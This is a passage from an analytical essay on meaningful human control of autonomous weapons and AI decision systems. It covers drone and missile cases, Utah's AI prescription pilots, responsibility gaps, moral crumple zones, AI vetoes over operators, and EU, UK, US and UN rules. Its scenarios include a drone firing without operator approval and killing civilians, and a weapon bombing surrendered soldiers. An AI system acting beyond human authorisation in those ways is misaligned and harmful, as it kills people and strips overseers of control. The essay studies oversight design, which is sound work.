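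Years of design and testing can similarly make up for having nobody operating a system while it acts. In its fully automatic mode, the C-RAM defence system applies judgments its engineers made earlier about which incoming objects are threats. A supervisor can also control a swarm of drones without following each one, if she quickly learns when some stray and can correct them. DiNapoli compares this to microwaving popcorn, where nobody controls each kernel but anyone can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn.

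The trade-off is convincing for reliability, because the more thoroughly engineers have tested a system, the less it needs someone to watch for malfunctions. It is less convincing for ethical reasoning about a particular case, because tests of how a weapon behaves can't establish who will be in the street when it fires. The swarm's mistakes are also more serious than a few burnt kernels, since the first one may kill someone before the supervisor hears of it.

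DiNapoli's own example of the law-abiding drone that fired one block before the clearing also suggests that control at the design stage cannot always replace control during the attack. If it could, he would have no reason to ask whether a human would have waited.

### Fifteen seconds to decide

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes a harder case in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It prompts an operator to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone has received neither approval nor refusal, and it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

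People who want control at the moment of action could say that this operator was reasoning, as they should, but lacked a working override. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to focus on the operator. Developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Someone also decided, or failed to notice, that the drone could fire without an answer from the operator. If it had held fire when no answer came, the operator's hesitation would have saved six lives. The most important decision about the override was therefore made before the strike, perhaps years earlier.

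Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* presents control as a series of judgments made over a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, against what and for how long. Operators guide and watch it, and end engagements that are going wrong. On this account, operators have in some ways the least control, because they may be overloaded, bored or too slow. Earlier choices also influence what they do. In Trabucco's example, an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it isn't.

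This describes how people influence a weapon more accurately than looking only at the operator does. But each person could have thought hard about their own part and judged it reasonably without anyone deciding that this strike was acceptable. The Reaper's designers may have assumed that operators would answer in time, the planner that a remote area would contain no civilians, and the operator that the drone would wait. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control.

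### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single answer for all weapons. They adapt five levels of control from Noel Sharkey and say where each would be acceptable:

| Level | Division of work | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as a default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as a default |
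| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people where no civilians are present, as on the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits of space and time are extremely tight |

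States would have to agree on each exception to the default. The exceptions would be "if-then" rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are predictable enough, then a person must supervise it and be able to veto its choices. An ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm would be a reason for a higher level of human control.

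The rules are stricter for human targets because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. A person who has to approve the attack can check for this. A veto offers less protection because automation bias gets worse when someone's only job is to override a machine's decisions.

The exception at level 5 brings Amoroso and Tamburrini closer to Wood. They accept that very tight limits could make a weapon's choices "reliably traceable to human operators". If a pilot fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini say the pilot chose the targets. But when a Brimstone searches a box on the map for anything that looks like a tank, they think the missile chooses. Wood's weapon in grid square D-14 does nearly the same thing, but he reaches the opposite conclusion.

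The first pilot has picked out particular tanks, whereas the soldier who names D-14 has picked out whatever fits a description. This matters only if the description might fit something the soldier would have spared, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering. That is unlikely in an empty desert over ten minutes. It becomes more likely as the box grows and the search gets longer, so there is probably no sharp line between the two cases.

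### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah moves from contemporaneous control to something much looser, in stages. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), doctors are involved as follows:

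| Stage | What doctors do | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Veto |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Reversal |
| Later patients | A doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Reversal, in the cases a doctor sees |

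The first stage can satisfy the broad definition. The doctors have authority and a working veto, and the arrangement allows them to think about the patient, though it doesn't ensure that they do.

In the second stage, the prescription takes effect before any doctor sees it. On a strict reading, this doesn't meet the definition, because nobody decides beforehand whether the patient should get the treatment. But people use acne creams for weeks, so a doctor who stops one after six days can still prevent most of its effects. Under the broad conception, that can reasonably count as control, though it couldn't for a drug whose first dose might kill.

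The third stage clearly no longer meets the definition. Doctors have some control over the system, but not over most of its prescriptions, which no doctor looks at. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, so doctors would probably discover a recurring fault within a few months. But each of the ten patients has only a 10% chance of having their prescription checked.

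Wood and DiNapoli could reply that people have shaped those outputs in advance. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, only for mild to moderate acne, and that it refers other patients to a doctor. These limits restrict the AI in advance, just as keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farms restricts the weapon. Moving the pilot to its next stage also requires 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

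These tests are sensible but weaker than they look. If the doctors see the AI's prescription before forming their own view, some of their agreement may be deference. And if the true rate of serious reactions were one in 300, there would still be about a 19% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

An earlier dispute in Utah shows how much the first stage reassures people. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to a pilot in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, which is a good answer only while the first stage lasts.

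Looser control may still be right for acne, where mistakes are usually minor and few cases raise a moral question. Utah requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. Another pilot, run by the company Legion, has to watch for patients who are suicidal or manic. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the pilot's first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews in advance, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards.

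### An event nobody foresaw

Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon into D-14 for two hours at night, having checked that farmers there never work after dark. Then a dam bursts, and villagers flee through the square on tractors. The weapon detects heavy, noisy vehicles and attacks them.

Wood would probably compare the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Civilians may be inside, and if the grenade kills them, it doesn't follow that the soldier had no control over it. This is a good reply about the decision to launch, but a grenade leaves no time to learn anything new. The commander may hear about the dam an hour before the weapon finds the tractors and be unable to do anything, in which case nobody controlled the attack on the villagers, even though she controlled the launch.

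Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee a better result. A supervisor would have to notice that the vehicles were tractors, understand why they were there and stop the weapon in time. The supervisor might be tired or watching twenty other weapons, and the enemy might jam the radio link.

If the chance of a surprise is again 1% in any ten minutes, the chance over two hours is about 11%. A supervisor who caught half of the surprises would reduce the chance of a disaster to just under 6%. Cutting the mission to twenty minutes would reduce it to 2% without relying on anyone's alertness, and doing both would reduce it to 1%. Limits set in advance can therefore protect civilians better than a supervisor does. But they work by making surprises rarer, and only someone who can still intervene can respond to a surprise once it has happened.

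Ethical reasoning done beforehand can be enough when a mission is short and its setting is closed enough that little could happen to change a conscientious person's mind. Otherwise, someone should keep the power to stop the mission unless there is no practical way to do so. Prior reasoning is not enough for the Harpy over a populated area, but it usually would be for a system that shoots down missiles at sea.

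In Utah, the surprise might be a face scan that shows bruises. The AI's task is only to assess acne, but a doctor who saw the scan might wonder whether someone was hitting the patient. In the third stage, probably nobody will look at the scan. The company could add a rule about bruises, but that rule wouldn't cover the next surprise. Unlike the villagers, these patients can message a doctor through the app at any time, but this protects them only if they know something is wrong and feel able to say so.

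## Responsibility, blame and reversing the roles

Whether a doctor needs to see the face scan with the bruises depends on why Utah wants doctors involved. A monthly sample may be enough to catch a fault in the prescriptions, but not to ensure that somebody takes an interest in each patient. Davidovic thinks debates about meaningful human control often go wrong by asking who should have control, and when, without first asking what the control is for. There are five common purposes, which call for different people:

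| Purpose | Who should have control | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whoever improves the results most, usually where the system is in use | To know when not to trust the system |
| Responsibility and accountability | Anyone, as long as the assignment is clear | Enough explanation to form a justified belief |
| Morality and dignity | A human who is the final link before the harm | The ability to reason morally |
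| Democratic engagement and consent | The people the system affects | Enough understanding to consent or object |
| Institutional stability | Whoever reassures the public | Perhaps only the appearance of control |

In the welfare office, these could be five different people. An analyst who tests the software on old cases might improve accuracy the most, while a director could take responsibility for every benefit wrongly stopped. Dignity calls for a caseworker who reads the file, and consent calls for a claimant who can appeal. A human signature might reassure the public even if the person signing never changes anything.

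The second purpose should also be divided, into accountability and responsibility. Accountability may require only that we know why the decision was A rather than B, and Davidovic points out that software can sometimes show this. Responsibility requires a person, because we can't yet hold machines responsible in any meaningful sense. But legal responsibility may not require anyone to have thought about the case. Under strict liability, the law could treat a system's owner as the one in "control" and hold them responsible when the system malfunctions.

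No single definition can serve all five purposes. The broad conception fits dignity and moral responsibility best, because these depend on someone having considered the case. It helps with safety only if the person's overrides improve the results, and it gives claimants no role. Anyone who insists on its five conditions should explain which purpose they have in mind.

### How a responsibility gap opens

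The argument from responsibility is that, without meaningful human control, there may be nobody to blame when a system causes harm:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had control over it.
2. Control requires knowledge of the relevant facts, the capacity to decide freely, and an opportunity to do something else.
3. Some autonomous systems leave nobody with all three.
4. We can't fairly blame the machine.
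5. So there are harms for which we can't fairly blame anyone.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how control normally passes from a machine's maker to its user. An operating manual describes how the machine will behave, which lets the user control it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

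Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work.

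The problem extends beyond machines that learn while in use. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) say that foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, are also hard to predict and interpret.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And the more the weapon acts on its own experience, the more blaming the programmers resembles blaming parents for what their adult children do.

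Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of 2007 but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. If it could, its destruction should concern us as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines.

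Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin, and grieving relatives can't learn who was responsible or why. Blaming the officer anyway would be unfair. Requiring a human to approve each attack doesn't fully solve the problem either. A fighter pilot may make the final decision but rely on a screen where an AI system has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the marks are wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

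### Denying the gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the first premise, at least if it means control at the moment of harm. This 2025 handbook chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car by then, but she knew the risk and chose to drive, so most people would hold her responsible. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can predict which ones. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap could remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

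The chapter also reverses Sparrow's analogy between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Their commanders don't control them, so Sparrow thinks it is hard to say who is responsible for what they do. The chapter replies that we would blame the officer who armed the child. We surely would, but partly because nobody should arm a child. It doesn't follow that we can blame someone who took a reasonable risk.

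The epilepsy example has the same limitation. It justifies blaming only people who take unreasonable risks with AI. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her it was safe to drive, many people would call the crash an accident. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist, and this knowledge alone doesn't make them blameworthy if they do. When the risk was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI, and society already shares the costs of those through insurance and taxes. The remaining worry is that AI could make such harms much more common.

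In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. On this view, you must answer for a harm if you caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if you weren't at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck did nothing wrong, but he would be callous to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation. If a self-driving car crashes because its software misread a gap in the fog and its owner had fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet, the engineer and the owner must both answer for it. Testers and regulators may have to as well.

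Kiener and Matthias could both be right, because a harm may leave nobody to blame even when many people owe an explanation for it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the debate about gaps follows older disputes about what responsibility is, and their disagreement seems to be an example. Under Kiener's view, Sparrow's grieving relatives would get an explanation, but they might not have anyone to blame.

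Others accept that responsibility gaps may exist but doubt that they matter. The handbook chapter considers two reasons for holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's worth. It argues that engineers can prevent further harm by fixing the system and that a funeral can affirm the victim's worth. The first point is convincing if the engineers do fix the system, but they have less reason to if nobody will blame them. The second is weak, because a family that has held a funeral will still want to know why their son died.

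*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome these gaps. This argument has some merit, since handing over the decisions can lighten a doctor's moral burden, as in the simulated hospital. But under the broad conception, someone has to carry that burden, because control requires a person to weigh the patients' claims.

Another response is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. A minister who had to resign over a robot's atrocity would have a good reason to be careful, though agreeing in advance to resign or pay compensation can't make the minister guilty of murder. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people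 legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people will blame whoever was nearest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator instead protects the technological system, at the operator's expense.

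One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's software normally overrides any command that would make the aircraft stall. That night, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the software handed control to the pilots without this protection. A junior pilot raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. The nose eventually rose so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

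American news reports focused more on the pilots' failure to understand the situation than on the sensors, which Airbus had begun to replace because of icing, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes the accident, only the pilot can officially have failed. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but objects that "human error" generally refers to operators, not designers.

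Not every accident has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

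In a more difficult case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking system was off because Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges.

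Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. According to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020), she denied being distracted by her phone, and federal investigators considered her failure the main cause of the crash. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* reports that the investigators also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its ineffective oversight of drivers and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the reduced charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

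### Does the broad definition protect the overseer?

The broad definition should protect people from blame for harm they never had a real chance to prevent. An overseer who lacks authority, information or a working override doesn't have meaningful control, so their employer can't claim that a human was in charge. The definition directs attention to the people who gave the overseer an impossible job and presented it as oversight, but it doesn't close the responsibility gap, because there may still be nobody to blame for the harm itself.

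The inclination condition could have the opposite effect. An employer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to attribute every failure to a lack of inclination, which sounds like a character flaw, rather than a lack of information, which is an excuse. The employer can then say that the drone supervisor could have looked, or that the caseworker should have spoken up. Uber's driver had a view of the road and a working brake, so she seems to have lacked only the readiness to keep watching. But Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases, and many hours of uneventful driving would probably affect most people in the same way.

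We could separate personal from institutional faults by asking how other conscientious people would do in the same job. Suppose 100 carefully chosen drivers did the job for six months. If five of them stopped watching the road, we could reasonably blame those five. If 70 did, most of the blame should fall on whoever designed the job, and replacing the driver would achieve little. A company can run a test like this in a simulator before anyone gets hurt. A company that hasn't done so shouldn't be able to defend itself by pointing to the overseer's lack of inclination.

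The definition therefore helps overseers only if the institution has to show that its arrangement works for ordinary conscientious people. It will leave them worse off if they have to prove that they were inclined to think for themselves.

### Letting the human decide first

Christen and colleagues would protect the overseer by reversing the roles. They divide control of a mission into two levels. People at the oversight level choose the tactics, and those at the operative level carry them out. When rescuers map a disaster area with a drone, for example, setting its speed and height is operative, while deciding to map the area again is oversight. A human or an AI system can be the main actor at each level, which gives four arrangements:

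| Arrangement | Oversight | Operation | How control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | Human | Chain of command |
| B | Human | AI | Meaningful human control, as people usually understand it |
| C | AI | Human | The AI advises and can veto |
| D | AI | AI | Left aside in 2023 as a distant possibility |

Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the human decides and the AI system can step in. If a drone were flying towards a stadium, the system would predict its path and display possible crash sites without recommending one, and the operator would choose. The system would intervene only if it detected signs of an error caused by stress, or if the choice was clearly wrong.

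One reason for the reversal is that people are bad at foreseeing an AI system's mistakes, as the lunar-lander experiment found, while human mistakes may be easier to predict. Another is that the person who makes the moral choice would also answer for it. Christen and colleagues also expect C to help manage information and speed up decisions. The gain in speed is doubtful, since a human has to decide before the system checks anything. The lunar-lander evidence is also incomplete, because it concerns how well people, not AI systems, predict human mistakes.

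They recognise this last problem and set four conditions:

1. The AI system must predict human mistakes at least as well as other people do.
2. There must be a clear procedure for responding to its recommendations, so that everyone knows who is responsible.
3. Its supervision must reduce the operator's stress and uncertainty, even though each intervention adds information and may increase time pressure.
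4. Someone must decide when a human may override its veto.

### Overriding the veto

Christen and colleagues leave the fourth condition open, although the whole proposal depends on it. In their example, the operator spares the children in the park and the AI system still recommends the park, but the operator makes the final decision. If the operator can always reject the system's view, the system only gives advice and has no veto. If the operator can never reject it, the system makes the final decision on who dies, and there may be nobody to blame for a wrong veto.

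An AI system with a veto could do the same kind of damage as the welfare reviewer, who spoiled more decisions than she fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators make 1,000 decisions, of which 40 are wrong. The system vetoes 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones:

- Wrong decisions vetoed: 0.90 × 40 = 36
- Right decisions vetoed: 0.05 × 960 = 48

So 48 of the 84 vetoes, or 57%, would be mistaken. A veto that nobody could override would block more good decisions than bad ones.

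One compromise is to let the system block slips but not moral disagreements, though a justified moral exception may look just like a slip. If the operator means to select an empty quarry and selects a school, the system should stop the command. But if the software only counts people, choosing the more crowded site to spare the children will also look like an error it should prevent.

The operator should therefore be able to override a veto by confirming that the choice was deliberate and giving a brief reason, such as "children in park". This would take a few seconds and leave a record. When there is more time and the harm would be irreversible, the system could require a second person to agree. Vetoes on firing a weapon could also be stricter than vetoes on holding fire, because a commander can often attack later but can't undo an attack. This wouldn't help in the drone case, because the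 drone will reach the stadium if nobody acts.

The Airbus already has this kind of veto. In normal operation, its software blocks commands that would cause a stall, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But reasonable people can disagree about where to crash the drone, whereas pilots agree on how to recover from a stall. Flight 447 also shows a risk of relying on such a veto. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, and lack of practice at flying by hand may have contributed to their failure to recover when the protection disappeared.

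### Is ethical reasoning safer with the roles reversed?

Arrangement C helps protect ethical reasoning by having the operator consider the case before the system recommends anything. This gives the operator the practice that Vallor fears supervisors will lose. But the system still selects which crash sites to display, and it can sway the operator afterwards, as the robot did in the missile experiments.

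A veto that rules out only clearly wrong choices might leave people's sense of responsibility intact. In the simulated delivery drone study, limiting the options didn't reduce that sense when two or more remained. This doesn't show that people would reason any better.

The reversal could also make the moral crumple zone worse. An operator who overrides a veto and turns out to be wrong will have ignored a recorded warning. Christen and colleagues think the operator would deserve the blame, but an operator who expects to be blamed may accept every veto. Operators would need the same protection for reasoned overrides as the caseworker.

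Deciding first takes time, so the reversal is also better suited to a commander who may have to bring down one drone in a career than to a caseworker with two hundred files a day.

Tsamados and colleagues propose another alternative to human supervision, in which people and AI systems share control as a team. They object that supervision fixes in advance who does which task, so it can't adapt when something unforeseen happens. This objection applies to C as much as to B, since both fix who decides first. A team that could swap roles during a mission would be more flexible, but it would be harder to work out afterwards who had made which decision. Making that clear was one of the main reasons for reversing the roles.

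## What laws and treaties ask of the human overseer

Organisations increasingly have to follow legal rules about the people who oversee AI, however they divide the work. The table compares five texts with the broad conception: the EU's AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main privacy law), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the draft from the UN weapons talks as it stood in December 2025.

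| Text | Authority | Information and time | Ability to reason ethically | Inclination | Working override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | Information, but no mention of time | "Competence" and training, not specifically in ethics | Awareness of automation bias | Yes, including a stop function |
| GDPR, with official guidance | Yes | All the relevant data | "Competence" | The reviewer must have a real influence on results | Power to change the decision |
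| UK Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A right to contest the decision |
| US directive | Yes | Training and clear displays | "Judgment", plus general principles on AI ethics | "Appropriate care" | Procedures for switching functions off |
| UN draft | A responsible chain of command | Training and foreseeable effects | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Measures against automation bias | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

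All five texts address authority and the power to change a result, which are the easiest conditions to write into a contract or technical specification, but they say much less about inclination.

### Makers and employers under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the caseworker's software would qualify. The Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use.

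Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that makes the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. There must also be a stop button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state", so it could not, for example, leave a self-driving car stopped in the fast lane.

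Article 26 requires the deployer, here the welfare office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with two hundred files a day lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no limit on her workload.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. A provider might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning. Neither article requires the office to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch.

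The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who simply agrees with the first catches no additional errors. If each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, 30% would still get past both, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent.

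These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under the new timetable, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

### When a human reviewer counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, mostly with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The AI Act requires an organisation to provide an overseer, whereas under the GDPR, involving a human can take a decision outside Article 22 altogether. This gives organisations a reason to involve someone in name only.

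In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". Someone who routinely applies an automated profile without any actual influence on the result does not meet this standard.

The last requirement is close to inclination because it concerns what the reviewer actually does. But influence is hard for an outsider to observe, as with the doctor who approved all 300 proposals.

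Courts have begun to apply these ideas. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of drivers were automated decisions because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally decides. It therefore matters how strongly people rely on a score, and the test that shows randomly varied recommendations to different overseers would provide good evidence.

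Under the British Act, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act requires anyone assessing this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. It doesn't list what the human involved must know or be able to do.

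The Act also makes it easier for organisations to use fully automated decisions. They can now make most significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. For the welfare office, this could be similar to having the reviewer see only appeals, which works only if the people harmed by the software appeal.

Stricter rules apply when a decision uses sensitive information, such as health data. They would probably cover a decision based partly on the hospice letter. But they might not apply if the software ignored the letter, even though ignoring it made the recommendation a bad one.

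### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Judgment can also consist of wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it.

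On this reading, a commander who carefully sets the limits on Wood's anti-tank weapon could satisfy the directive without being able to call the weapon back. The directive also requires training for operators, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces start using them. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must do so "with appropriate care".

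A weapon must finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. This requirement partly addresses the worry that a commander's judgment becomes outdated. It would stop a weapon that left grid square D-14, but it wouldn't help the villagers who fled through the square on tractors, because the weapon would still be within the intended area and time.

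The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without approval from Congress or other governments. Binding other countries would require a treaty.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair kept revising. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 is softer. It says that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it.

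Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move could matter a great deal because if existing law already requires human control, a state without it is breaking the law now, whereas a new requirement would bind only the states that accept it.

The December draft is unusual in mentioning ethics. As part of a responsible chain of command, a human must assess the legal obligations, and states should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Most of the other measures concern the weapon. States should limit its targets, how long it runs, the area it covers and how many attacks it can make by itself. It shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without a human. States should also train operators, give them understandable displays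 and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, welcomed the provisions on training and displays because it regards users' understanding of a weapon as a key part of meaningful human control. But the draft doesn't require that operators have time to deliberate, and it doesn't protect operators who refuse a recommendation.

On timing, the draft is closer to Wood's view than to Amoroso and Tamburrini's. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that in May 2025 the chair asked governments whether people could exercise control before the system selects a target. The December text requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it have a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would meet this requirement if it destroyed itself after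 an hour.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called the agreed elements a "monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia agreed that human control was important but said that states should choose its forms and methods.

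By then the delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". In a United Nations transcript of the final day's talks, Türkiye said that this phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Campaigners had noticed the move away from "meaningful" control. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page for the session lists a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", and Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them.

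The definition settles one question on which Wood disagreed with Amoroso and Tamburrini, at least for the purposes of the talks. The chair distinguished between weapons sent against a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, and weapons that decide what to hit within a class of targets. The second kind counts as autonomous. Wood's weapon, which attacks any armoured vehicle in D-14, would therefore count, while missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves probably would not. The definition leaves open whether the soldier who sends Wood's weapon has meaningful control over it.

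### What governments decided in November 2026

The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol, but the conference didn't agree. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

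The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Forty-two states had declared by September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

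Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.
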